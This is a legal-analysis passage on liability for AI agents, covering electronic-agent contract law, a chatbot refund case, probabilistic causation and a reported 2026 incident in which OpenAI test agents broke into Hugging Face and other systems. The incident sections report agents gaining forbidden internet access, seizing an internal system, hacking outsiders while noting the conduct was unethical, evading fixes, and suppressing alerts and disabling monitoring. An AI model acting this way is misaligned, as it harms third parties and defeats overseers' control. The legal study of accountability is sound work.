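The user might try to get her money back from the hotel by arguing that she never agreed to the booking. Section 14 of the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, makes this difficult. It allows electronic agents, which are programs that act without a person reviewing each step, to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The drafters wrote the act in 1999, but they expected that programs might one day learn and devise their own instructions, and they suggested that courts could interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

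If a human assistant had made the booking against her instructions, the user could have argued that the assistant had no authority to make it. The hotel could still have held her to the booking if she had led the hotel to believe the assistant had authority. Otherwise, the hotel could have sought compensation from the assistant. American agency law treats a program as its user's instrument, not a legal agent, so a court is more likely to treat the program's booking as her own.

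Section 10 of the act lets people undo some mistakes, but mainly those they make themselves when dealing with another party's program, such as typing 11 instead of 1 on a website that offers no chance to correct it. Here the user's own software made the mistake. The ordinary law of mistake could help if the hotel had reason to notice the error. A booking of 300 rooms for one guest would give it reason, but a single non-refundable room would not look like a mistake.

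These rules settle who is bound by the contract with the hotel. They do not settle whether the agent's provider should reimburse the user.

In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a Canadian tribunal dealt with a mistake by a company's own software. After a grandmother's death in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. Its answer linked to another page on the website, where the airline's policy ruled out the reduction after travel. Air Canada refused to pay Moffatt the reduction.

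The tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected this argument, holding that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The loss was purely economic, but the claim succeeded because careless statements are an exception to the usual rule against recovering such losses.

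Moffatt is a small-claims decision and does not bind other courts. It also involved a single company, which ran the chatbot, wrote the refund policy and kept the money. If courts hold people responsible for the software they use, the hotel can argue that the user is responsible for her agent. The decision would help her more if the hotel's own chatbot had told her agent that the room was refundable, but she would still have to persuade a court that her agent's reliance on that statement counts as hers.

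### An update that increases failures by half

Even a claim against a single careless company can fail because nobody can show which losses its carelessness caused. Suppose an agent fails at a booking task in 2 per cent of runs. Its provider then releases a faulty update without proper testing, and the failure rate rises to 3 per cent. If b is the old failure rate and r is the new one, the chance that the update caused any particular failure is

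(r − b)/r = (3 − 2)/3 = 1/3

In most civil cases, a claimant must show that the defendant's fault more likely than not caused the loss, which means a probability above one half. If these rates are the only evidence, the probability that fault caused the loss is one third for every claimant, so they all lose.

Suppose the agent makes 100,000 bookings after the update and each failure costs its user $300. The update raises the number of failures from 2,000 to 3,000, and users' total losses from $600,000 to $900,000. The provider pays nothing towards the extra $300,000.

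American courts have used similar reasoning about drugs. In 1995 a federal appeals court rejected claims that Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, had caused birth defects, because the families' experts had not shown that it more than doubled the risk. Europe's presumption for complex cases would not change the result here even if the directive covered lost money, because a probability of one third does not make a causal link likely.

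Alternatively, the law could make the provider pay each claimant in proportion to the probability that its update caused the loss. Each of the 3,000 users would receive $100, a third of the $300 loss, and the provider would pay $300,000 in total, which equals the harm the update caused.

| Failure rate after the update | Failures the update added | Chance that it caused any one failure | Provider pays under the usual standard | Provider pays in proportion |
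| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 1,000 | 33% | Nothing | $300,000 |
| 3.9% | 1,900 | 49% | Nothing | $570,000 |
| 4.1% | 2,100 | 51% | $1,230,000 | $630,000 |

Under the usual standard, the provider pays too little if the update less than doubles the failure rate, and too much if the update more than doubles it. At a failure rate of 4.1 per cent, the provider owes full compensation for all 4,100 failures, including the 2,000 that would have happened anyway. At every failure rate, proportional liability gives the provider the right financial incentive to test updates.

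But proportional liability compensates individuals inaccurately. At a failure rate of 3 per cent, the 1,000 users the update harmed receive a third of what they lost, while 2,000 others are paid for losses it did not cause. Sending thousands of $100 payments is practical only if users can claim as a group, which contract terms often prevent. Proportional liability also requires the failure rates, which usually only the provider has.

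Courts have accepted proportional liability only in limited situations, including some medical malpractice cases. In Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980), women blamed their cancers and other injuries on DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy, but could not identify which of about 200 manufacturers had supplied it. The Supreme Court of California allowed them to recover from manufacturers in proportion to each one's market share, but they still had to prove that DES had caused their injuries. A user of the booking agent, by contrast, knows who released the update but not whether it caused her loss.

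The figure of one third assumes that the update was the only change, although hotels may have redesigned their websites in the same week. It also assumes that the update did not fix any old failures. If it fixed half of them, only 1 of the 3 percentage points comes from old failures, and the update caused the other 2. The chance that the update caused any particular failure is then two thirds, so every claim succeeds.

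Evidence about a particular booking can change the probability too. A provider can rerun an old request on both versions of its software, whereas a doctor cannot go back and treat the same patient without the drug. Suppose the provider repeats the Chicago booking 1,000 times on each version, and the old one gets it wrong 5 times and the new one 300 times. The chance that the update caused this user's loss is then (300 − 5)/300, or about 98 per cent. The average rise may be only from 2 to 3 per cent because the update made the agent misinterpret "flexible" rates but left most other bookings unaffected.

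Such a test requires the old version of the agent, a record of the user's request and a copy of the website as the agent saw it. The agent provider may not be able to run the old version if the model developer has withdrawn the underlying model. A duty to keep these records for a year or two could help claimants more than a change in the standard of proof.

### Can a court separate the contributions?

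Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, think better records will not solve the problem. They argue that an agent's behaviour is partly random, changes through interaction with its user and adapts to new situations, so nobody can reliably separate the human's contribution from the machine's. They want the law to treat the two contributions as equivalent where reasonable record-keeping cannot establish who contributed what. For injuries and losses, they would replace the search for a cause with strict liability or no-fault compensation, organised by enterprise or by sector.

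Huberman (2020), in *Tort Law, Corrective Justice and the Problem of Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, describes a related difficulty with software that learns. Even if a designer was careless, a claimant may be unable to show that the carelessness, rather than something the software later learnt from its surroundings, caused the harm.

Kim replies that the real difficulty is causation spread over many people. The Chicago booking fits this view better. A good log would record what the user asked for, what the hotel's website displayed and whether the agent asked a question before it paid. The contributions are separate, but they come from several firms that can blame one another. Mukherjee and Chang's argument is stronger if the agent has a memory. Suppose the user had accepted non-refundable rooms on her last ten trips, and the agent had inferred that she cared more about price than about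 refunds. Her own choices would then have contributed to the mistake, and it might not be possible to tell from a log how much.

The faulty update does not fit either explanation well. One firm released it and the users did nothing unusual, but a user cannot prove that it caused her loss without evidence about her particular booking. This difficulty comes from chance, so it would remain even if a court could identify everyone involved.

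The remedy depends on which of these explanations is correct. If human and machine contributions are inseparable, it makes sense to stop looking for a cause and compensate users through a general scheme. If the contributions can be separated but are spread across several firms, the law could make one firm pay the user and let it recover the money from the others, as Britain does with the insurers of self-driving cars. The agent provider would be the obvious choice, because it decides when the agent must ask for confirmation and usually has the best records of what the agent did.

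## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for more than 18 million developers. OpenAI had not sold these agents to anyone, and no employee had told them to attack Hugging Face. Product-safety law usually assumes that somebody has sold the product and that a human act led to the harm, so the lawsuits over the breach cannot rely on either assumption.

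### The breach and the warnings before it

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents were not supposed to have internet access, and the company had turned off some safeguards so the results would show what the models could do. A research model that only OpenAI could use carried out much of the activity. OpenAI described the attack as an unintended by-product of the agents' attempts to solve the test problems.

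About 700 agents took part, according to ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The attack lasted roughly two and a half days and exposed confidential files and credentials. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's disclosures to reconstruct what the company noticed and when.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
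| --- | --- |
| 26 May | An OpenAI team sees unauthorised internet access in the tests but does not shut them down |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff advise that the tests need not stop |
| 5 July | Another alert reveals that agents have taken control of an internal system |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests after partial fixes |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
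| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 20 July | OpenAI confirms that its own models were involved |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the research models and finds the last active copy |

Other victims became known later. In June an OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

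### Why product liability hardly applies

Suppose a carmaker tests a prototype on its own track, and the car breaks through the fence and wrecks a neighbour's greenhouse. The neighbour would sue for negligence, because strict product liability is of little use when the carmaker has not sold the prototype. OpenAI is in a similar position. Section 402A applies to sellers whose product reaches a user or consumer. Courts have extended strict liability to firms that lease products or hand out samples, but those firms had still supplied the product to somebody.

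OpenAI also used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its commercial models, in the tests. That probably makes no difference, because the copies it tested were its own and ran with some safeguards off, unlike the model a customer would receive.

The tests for design defects don't fit well either. Ordinary consumers have no expectations about an unreleased research model. A court could weigh the cost of better safeguards against the risk, but it would then be judging how OpenAI ran an experiment, which is a matter for negligence. OpenAI's report would help a claimant argue negligence, because it concludes that the guardrails on its public systems would have detected the attack as unsafe. A safeguard that only alerted staff would not have spoiled the test in the way that stopping the models from attempting any attack would have.

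The 2024 European directive would not help Hugging Face either, since it covers neither companies' losses nor harm during testing.

The type of harm is another obstacle. The breach injured nobody and, as far as is known, broke no equipment. Hugging Face's losses are probably the cost of investigating the attack and securing its systems. Developers who depend on its platform would find it even harder to recover their losses. In Southern California Gas Leak Cases (2019), local businesses had lost customers when a leak at a gas storage facility drove residents away. The Supreme Court of California ruled that the businesses could not recover these losses because they were purely economic.

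Certification was not yet relevant because it is tied to release, and the models had not been released. There was nothing to recall because OpenAI held every copy. Even so, the company found a copy still running six days after it began shutting down the research models.

### The nonprofit's lawsuit

Hugging Face is the obvious claimant, because California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act lets the owner of a computer system sue for losses caused by unauthorised access. Hugging Face has not sued, but Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, attributed Hugging Face's inaction to unspecified "structural reasons", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

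The agents did not break into LASST's computers, so LASST relies on the computer-crime statute indirectly, through California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows claimants to challenge business practices that break another law. LASST argues that OpenAI broke the statute and that its practices were also unfair in themselves. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, quotes LASST's complaint about OpenAI "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making", which means leaving other people to bear them.

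A private claimant under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the practice it challenges. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the breach. That may count as a loss, because in California Medical Association v. Aetna (2023) the Supreme Court of California accepted the staff time that a doctors' association had diverted to respond to an insurer's policy. OpenAI can argue that LASST, a group devoted to AI safety, was doing its ordinary work when it explained an AI safety incident.

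LASST is seeking an injunction rather than damages. The injunction would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without authorisation, whether directly or through AI agents. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, it appears to be the first public case that seeks to hold a developer liable for harm by AI agents acting outside its control.

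### What section 1714.46 removes

LASST expects OpenAI to argue that the agents, not the company, did the hacking. Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant. They may not assert as a defence "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

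The section began as Assembly Bill 316, which the governor signed in October 2025, according to *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's office. The bill was mostly a precaution. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no defendant who had escaped liability by blaming an autonomous AI system. It cited Air Canada's failed argument about its chatbot as an example of an attempt.

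Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts would read the bill as excluding any evidence about an AI system, including evidence a defendant needs to dispute causation or foreseeability. Amendments of 2 September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remain available, according to a California Legislature floor analysis. The final text lets a defendant raise any other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and present evidence that someone else was at fault.

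| Argument a developer might make | Effect of section 1714.46 |
| --- | --- |
| The agents caused the harm by themselves | Barred |
| No reasonable developer would have anticipated the attack | Allowed |
| The harm would have happened anyway | Allowed |
| The victim's own weak security contributed | Allowed |
| No employee knew what the agents were doing | Probably allowed, if the claimant has to prove knowledge |

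Section 1714.46 mainly affects legal causation. In the chatbot cases, defendants can argue that a suicide broke the causal chain between the product and the death, because the victim made a choice. The section treats an agent as a tool for this purpose, however independently it behaves, so a developer cannot argue that the agent's choice broke the chain.

The section does not create strict liability. The committee noted that claimants must still prove every element of their claims. Mondaq's *California eliminates the autonomous AI defense* calls the ban "narrow but targeted". It may be narrower than it looks. A developer cannot argue that it is not liable because the agents acted on their own, but it can use much of the same evidence to argue that they acted so strangely that nobody could have foreseen it. A jury may find the two arguments hard to tell apart.

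The wording is also a problem for LASST, because the section covers AI that allegedly caused "a harm to the plaintiff" and the agents harmed Hugging Face. LASST lost staff time because it chose to respond, so OpenAI could argue that the section does not apply. LASST's best answer is that its loss was a predictable result of the breach, but this gives it another causal step to prove. Hugging Face would not have this problem if it sued.

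### Can a company know about an act that no employee chose?

The bigger obstacle for LASST is the computer-crime statute's knowledge requirement, which Section 1714.46 does not remove. The statute covers a person who "knowingly" and without permission accesses a computer system or causes someone else to access it. LASST alleges both that the agents acted knowingly and that OpenAI's employees or officers had actual knowledge or were wilfully blind.

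According to LASST's complaint, an independent report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that some agents wrote in their reasoning that their conduct was "out of scope and unethical". If a human employee had written this during a break-in, a court might well have attributed the employee's knowledge to the company. But American law generally treats a program as an instrument, which has no knowledge to attribute. Section 1714.46 does not change that, because it removes a defence without making agents capable of knowledge in law. The reasoning may be more useful as evidence of what OpenAI's staff would have learnt if they had been reading it.

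According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST claims that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok without proper safeguards. By 7 July some employees knew that agents had reached the internet and taken over an internal system, but OpenAI says it learnt only afterwards that agents had got into Hugging Face's systems.

A person can knowingly cause unauthorised access without choosing each target. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself across the early internet and disrupted thousands of computers. In United States v. Morris (1991), a federal appeals court upheld his conviction for intentional unauthorised access, although he had not meant to cause the damage. But Morris had written the program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI's staff gave their agents hacking problems to solve inside a test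 environment and did not choose for them to hack outsiders.

Wilful blindness could fill this gap. The US Supreme Court set out the usual test in Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB (2011), a patent case. The defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it. The decision to resume the tests on 7 July helps LASST prove the first part. The second part is harder to prove because OpenAI's monitoring tools raised alerts and the company attempted repairs. Ignoring a warning is usually careless or reckless, and the Court held that recklessness is not enough.

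LASST might also argue that a company running enough tests knows that some agent will eventually break out. Suppose one test in 1,000 leads to a break-in and the company plans 3,000 more. The probability of at least one break-in is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The company would be almost certain that someone would suffer a break-in, but would not know who. American tort law generally does not treat this kind of statistical knowledge as intent. A manufacturer that sells a million toasters can be sure that a few will start fires, but courts would not generally find that it caused those fires intentionally.

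On the present evidence, the computer-crime claim therefore looks weaker than a negligence claim by Hugging Face would be. LASST's separate claim that OpenAI's practices were unfair may have a better chance, since it depends less on what anyone knew about this attack. The injunction LASST wants has the same weakness as the computer-crime claim. If it forbids only knowing access, OpenAI could respond to another break-in by again saying that nobody knew about it.

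### Was the attack foreseeable?

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, started investigating OpenAI after the attack and sued it on 16 November 2026, as Huo (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. The state's suit relies much less on what OpenAI knew about the attack as it happened. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had decided to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The office also says OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and ignored or missed signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack. It blames a company culture that put growth ahead of safety.

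The complaint also objects to accounts of "rogue" AI, likening them to science fiction. Nguyen and colleagues develop this objection, arguing that an agent has no intent of its own and that its output results from human decisions about goals, safeguards and supervision. They prefer the term "AI model hazards", meaning ordinary safeguard failures for which a company can be held accountable. An investigator who starts by asking why a model misbehaved is likely to treat the event as mysterious, which helps the company argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

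OpenAI gives a different account of the cause in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. The company says it first regarded the breach mainly as a security problem, but later concluded that the models had resorted to "misaligned" strategies, ones their developers did not intend, to solve hard tasks. It adds that such behaviour can have consequences that developers "may not have anticipated". Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that an OpenAI spokesperson said California was singling out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

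The dates favour the state. By 7 July, OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet and seize control of an internal system, and the company restarted the tests anyway. Damage to some outside computer system was by then an obvious possibility, which is enough even if nobody predicted that the victim would be Hugging Face. OpenAI could have said more plausibly that such behaviour was new if the attack had happened without warning in May.

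Some of the other evidence that the July attack was foreseeable is weak. OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint. Those incidents make the attack more foreseeable only if they happened earlier and OpenAI knew about them. LASST's complaint also lists a May attack on RubyGems, which distributes software to programmers, but that attack came to light only after July. Warnings also look clearer in hindsight, so a court would need to know how many similar alerts had proved harmless.

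OpenAI's remark about the other labs could hurt its case, because the problem is harder to call unforeseeable if every major lab has identified it. The remark might help OpenAI show that it was as careful as its competitors, but industry custom is not a complete defence. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), two tugs without working radios missed storm warnings and lost their barges. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. AI companies may be similarly slow. METR has told Congress that many of them rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*).

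Nguyen and colleagues are right that the legal case should start with the company's decisions, but they go too far in saying there is no evidence that the agents could not be controlled. According to LASST's complaint, agents quickly found a new way to communicate after OpenAI's partial fixes in July, which suggests that they were difficult to control even for people who were trying. This does not excuse OpenAI, because a company that cannot predict what its agents will do has more reason to check that they are contained. If the law treated AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity, developers would be strictly liable, and a court would not need to decide whether OpenAI had been careless.

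### Public nuisance as a substitute

The state makes two claims. Under the Unfair Competition Law, it accuses OpenAI of unfair and unlawful practices and of misleading the public about its monitoring and its secure test environments. The accusation of misleading the public does not raise the problem of autonomy, because people at OpenAI made those statements before the agents acted.

The state also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance. California defines a nuisance broadly, as something that harms health or interferes with the use of property. A nuisance is public if it affects a considerable number of people. Classic examples are a blocked road and a factory that fills a town with fumes. The state does not have to show that anybody sold a product or that a product was defective. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) argues that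 the public should not have to pay for protection from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

American governments have often sued manufacturers for public nuisance, with mixed results. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. In 2021 the Supreme Court of Oklahoma overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers. It held that the state's nuisance law did not cover making and selling lawful products, partly because a manufacturer no longer controls its product after the sale.

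That objection is much weaker against OpenAI, because it still controlled the agents when they did the damage. In this respect its tests are more like the factory's fumes than paint on somebody else's wall. The lead-paint case also suggests that the state can win by proving that a company knew about the hazard in general, since the paint companies did not have to know which children would be poisoned. LASST, by contrast, has to show that OpenAI knew about the access itself, or was wilfully blind to it.

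OpenAI's best reply is that hacking violates the private rights of the computers' owners, and that many private wrongs do not necessarily amount to violating a public right. A blocked road affects everyone who needs to use it, while most people have never had an OpenAI agent in their computer. The state answers that any system connected to the internet could be next. OpenAI can also say that the danger has passed because it has strengthened its safeguards, but in October it reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

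The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. The total would depend on what counts as a violation. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. Misleading statements could cost far more. In a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, the Supreme Court of California counted violations by the number of people the salesmen had misled. By that method, a misleading promise to a million users could lead to penalties of $2.5 billion, though judges can set a lower amount per violation.

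### The inquiries

Neither lawsuit seems to have produced a ruling by early December 2026. Several investigations are also under way, including ones by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a Senate subcommittee and a group of states acting together, according to Nguyen and colleagues. The FTC's inquiry also covers Anthropic and other AI companies. California, Florida, Alabama and Montana have their own inquiries. Florida, which had already sued OpenAI in June, asked a court on 28 September to stop the company from developing models without independent oversight.

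The investigators depend heavily on OpenAI for evidence. California alleges that the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively. It has published its own technical report and commissioned a report from METR, but that report did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, which is central to any claim that the company was careless.

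None of the American investigators is a product-safety regulator with NHTSA's power to order a better repair. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires developers to report certain incidents to the state. As enacted, it counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, though it also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The law therefore partly keeps the old assumption that serious harm is physical.

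Other developers face the same uncertainty. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question, according to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026).

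## Proposals to adapt negligence and defect

Many legal scholars want to keep fault and defect as the basis of liability for AI but change how courts apply them. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues that AI agents largely resemble ordinary products and that tort law needs to be refined rather than replaced.

### The economic argument

In economic terms, liability law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them by putting losses on the people who can best prevent them. Herbosch applies this idea to developers, deployers and victims.

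Herbosch would make developers of complex AI systems strictly liable, because even they cannot fully predict how their systems will behave, so customers cannot make an informed choice. Suppose a business replaces its lawyer with an AI tool and loses money because of bad advice. If the business had known how often the tool was wrong, it could have checked the important answers or bought a better tool, and there would be little need for liability. Under Herbosch's proposal, careless customers would receive less compensation, and the law would expect more care from customers who know more about the system's limits.

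A cyclist hit by a semi-autonomous car did not choose the system and may not know it is there, so leaving her with the loss would not prevent accidents. Herbosch would let her claim against both the developer and the deployer, though the deployer would be liable only if relying on the system was unreasonable.

AI can benefit people who never pay for it. Safer cars protect other road users, and software that helps discover drugs may save future patients. Developers who pay for all the harm but receive only part of the benefit may build too little. Herbosch suggests spreading some of the cost through compulsory insurance or public subsidies.

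He sees no need for a new branch of law because carmakers and drug companies raise the same issues. But ideally he would hold developers strictly liable in most cases. That would be a large change from current American law, under which courts usually judge a design by whether a reasonable alternative existed.

Herbosch also assumes that AI systems perform specific tasks, so the kinds of harm they can cause are easy to list. A program that reads scans can miss a tumour, and a driverless car can hit somebody. He accepts that this may change as systems become more autonomous. The assumption is already less true of general-purpose agents, which can delete files, misjudge job applicants or, as OpenAI found, attack a company unconnected with their task.

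### A lesson from medical malpractice

As with the faulty booking update, a claimant may be unable to show that a careful developer would have prevented the harm. Herbosch points out that courts already face this problem in medical cases, because some patients would have died even with perfect treatment.

Some courts compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery. In Herskovits v. Group Health (1983), a late diagnosis of lung cancer had allegedly reduced a man's chance of surviving five years from 39 to 25 per cent. He would probably have died anyway, so his family would have lost under the usual standard of proof. The Supreme Court of Washington let the claim proceed. If a court values the lost chance at 14 per cent of full compensation, a family with losses of $1 million receives $140,000.

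Herbosch thinks the same approach should apply when doctors use AI and suggests extending it to other fields. Legislators could instead shift the burden of proof, as the abandoned AI Liability Directive would have done in some cases. Courts could also treat keeping good logs as part of reasonable care.

The loss-of-chance doctrine may not suit cases outside medicine. A doctor agrees to protect a patient's chance of recovery, but the developer of a driverless car makes no such promise to a cyclist. Some states reject the doctrine even in medical cases, as the Supreme Court of Texas did in 1993. The doctrine also requires reliable probabilities. Cancer researchers publish survival rates, but the failure rate of one version of an agent may be recorded only in its developer's files.

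### Poor training data as a manufacturing defect

Herbosch's most original proposal would restore strict liability by using the category of manufacturing defects, for which a manufacturer is liable however careful it was.

The proposal depends on what counts as the product. On a broad view, an AI product includes its training process, so bad training data is part of a bad design. On a narrow view, the product is only the finished parameters and operations that turn an input into an output. Training is then more like manufacturing, and the data more like a component or raw material. If a scan-reading program misses tumours because somebody labelled cancerous scans as healthy, a court taking the narrow view could treat the bad labels like bad steel in an axle.

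However, the claimant must still show that the product departs from its intended design. Suppose the developer required two radiologists to check every label, but a contractor skipped the second check. The finished program then arguably departs from its design. But if the developer deliberately chose a small, cheap set of scans, the program matches its intended design, however badly it performs.

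The proposal therefore works better for botched data than for inadequate data. Herbosch would consider extending it to inadequate training in general, but almost any AI error can look like the result of inadequate training, so that extension would leave design defects with little separate role. He also acknowledges that no established case law treats training data this way.

### When nobody foresaw the exact accident

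Developers can also argue that they could not have foreseen what an agent did. Herbosch answers that negligence law requires only the general kind of harm to be foreseeable. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, examines where in a lawsuit American courts should apply that principle. The article covers only personal injuries caused by agents that carry out multi-step tasks with little or no supervision.

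In one of Abungu's examples, an agent that controls household devices turns on an electric stove while the resident is asleep. Something nearby catches fire, and the resident suffers burns. If the agent was trying to warm the house after the heating failed, the developer would say that nobody could have predicted this.

Foreseeability can matter at three stages of such a case. A judge first decides whether the developer owed the resident a duty of care. A jury then usually decides whether the developer was careless and whether that carelessness was closely enough linked to the injury. In most states, judges consider foreseeability when deciding duty, and many look closely at the particular facts. If the judge finds this sequence of events unforeseeable, the case ends before a jury hears it.

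Abungu wants judges to ask a more general question at this first stage and to accept that autonomous agents can injure people through malfunction, misuse or misalignment. The jury would consider the stove and the broken heating later, so the developer could still argue that the fire was a freak event.

The justification is that developers choose to make agents unpredictable. A developer may specify a reward and let training determine how the agent earns it. This improves performance, but the developer gives up some understanding and control. Abungu thinks it would be unfair to let developers use that unpredictability as a defence.

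Developers could reply that they have no realistic alternative. The more transparent methods that Abungu mentions, such as decision trees, cannot do what a modern agent does. Abungu answers that preferring performance to transparency is still a choice, and that an industry's habits do not prove that it took reasonable care. But a developer can choose to build something unpredictable without being able to foresee a particular fire. Abungu's argument may therefore be a better case for strict liability than for a looser test of foreseeability.

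The practical effect would also vary by state, because Arizona and Wisconsin have already removed foreseeability from the question of duty. Elsewhere, the change would let more injured people take their claims to a jury, which could still reject them. It would not help Hugging Face or the user with the wrong hotel room, because neither suffered a personal injury.

### Using the system as evidence of fault

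A claimant who reaches a jury still needs evidence that somebody was at fault. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose looking for that evidence in the AI system's observable traits. This is more conservative than their earlier argument for liability that does not depend on separating human and machine contributions.

| Trait of the system | Where to look | What it may show about the people responsible |
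| --- | --- | --- |
| Its goals | Reward function, training examples | What they wanted the system to do |
| Its predictions | Risk scores, warnings in logs | Which dangers they could have foreseen |
| Its safeguards | Filters, approval steps, test records | Whether they took reasonable care |

If a developer trains a chatbot to maximise engagement above all else, and it foreseeably produces harmful or addictive content, the choice of that goal may be evidence that the developer was reckless or careless. In the Cruise crash of 2023, the car's sensors detected and tracked the pedestrian, but its software failed to detect that she was trapped under the car. A court could therefore focus on how Cruise's engineers designed the car's routine for pulling over after a collision.

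Mukherjee and Chang compare risk logs to the internal safety studies that courts have long used against manufacturers. They also propose a graph of the people, organisations and AI systems involved and their interactions, which could help when one agent creates others. If a user asks for a market report and the agent creates several more agents that copy protected material, the graph would show who set the goal, who allowed the agent to create others and who left out a safeguard.

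The traits can mislead, however. Training can produce behaviour that nobody specified, so a reward function may reveal little about why an agent caused harm. The proposal would also count information in a system's training data as evidence of what its developer could have foreseen. Large language models learn from texts about almost every known danger, so this rule could make nearly any harm foreseeable. And if logs become the main evidence against developers, some will keep fewer of them unless the law requires logging.

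The method also leaves some elements of a claim unproved. Showing what a developer should have known can establish negligence, but it does not establish the knowledge required for the computer-crime claim against OpenAI. Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge that their method does not establish factual cause either. It may show that a developer left out a sensible safeguard without showing that the safeguard would have prevented the accident.

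### Who controls and understands the risk

Miriam Buiten, who studies the economics of law, would set the standard for defects according to who controls a risk and who knows about it. Only the manufacturer can prevent bad soldering in a toaster, for example, so it should be strictly liable. The same applies to serious inherent dangers that buyers cannot easily judge. Prices will then include the cost of accidents, and people will buy fewer of the dangerous products.

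She prefers to judge a flawed design by weighing the cost of a safer design, because careful use may prevent the accident more cheaply. A car owner can replace worn tyres, so the manufacturer should not have to pay when they fail. The user should also bear the consequences of misuse, unless the manufacturer could have foreseen it and prevented it cheaply.

AI disrupts this division because users have less control over an autonomous system than over an ordinary tool, but manufacturers do not gain all the control that users lose. Users may also misjudge the risk, because AI makes different mistakes from people. In 2016, for example, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect the white side of a lorry against a bright sky.

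Buiten would make manufacturers responsible for design, testing and updates, and users responsible for supervising the product where they can. Users of highly autonomous systems would bear some responsibility for choosing to use them. She expects faulty training data to count as a design problem in most cases, which conflicts with Herbosch's view.

Her principle is less helpful when one party controls a danger and another understands it. A developer that has published a model's weights may understand a danger but be unable to remove it, while a deployer can limit the model's access but may not understand the danger. Buiten suggests that courts should rely more on regulatory standards and certification. That would make decisions more predictable, but no standard can cover every task of a general-purpose agent.

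### Comparing machines with people

Another way to judge an AI system is by whether it is safer than the people it replaces. In 2017 Mark Geistfeld of New York University proposed a version of this test for driverless cars. All cars running the same software in effect share one driver, so he would judge that driver by the performance of the whole fleet.

Under one proposal, a fleet of self-driving vehicles would count as reasonably safe in how it drives if testing before sale showed that it would have at most half as many crashes as human drivers, and a single crash would not prove otherwise. The manufacturer would have to warn buyers about the remaining risk and would still be liable for broken hardware and programming errors.

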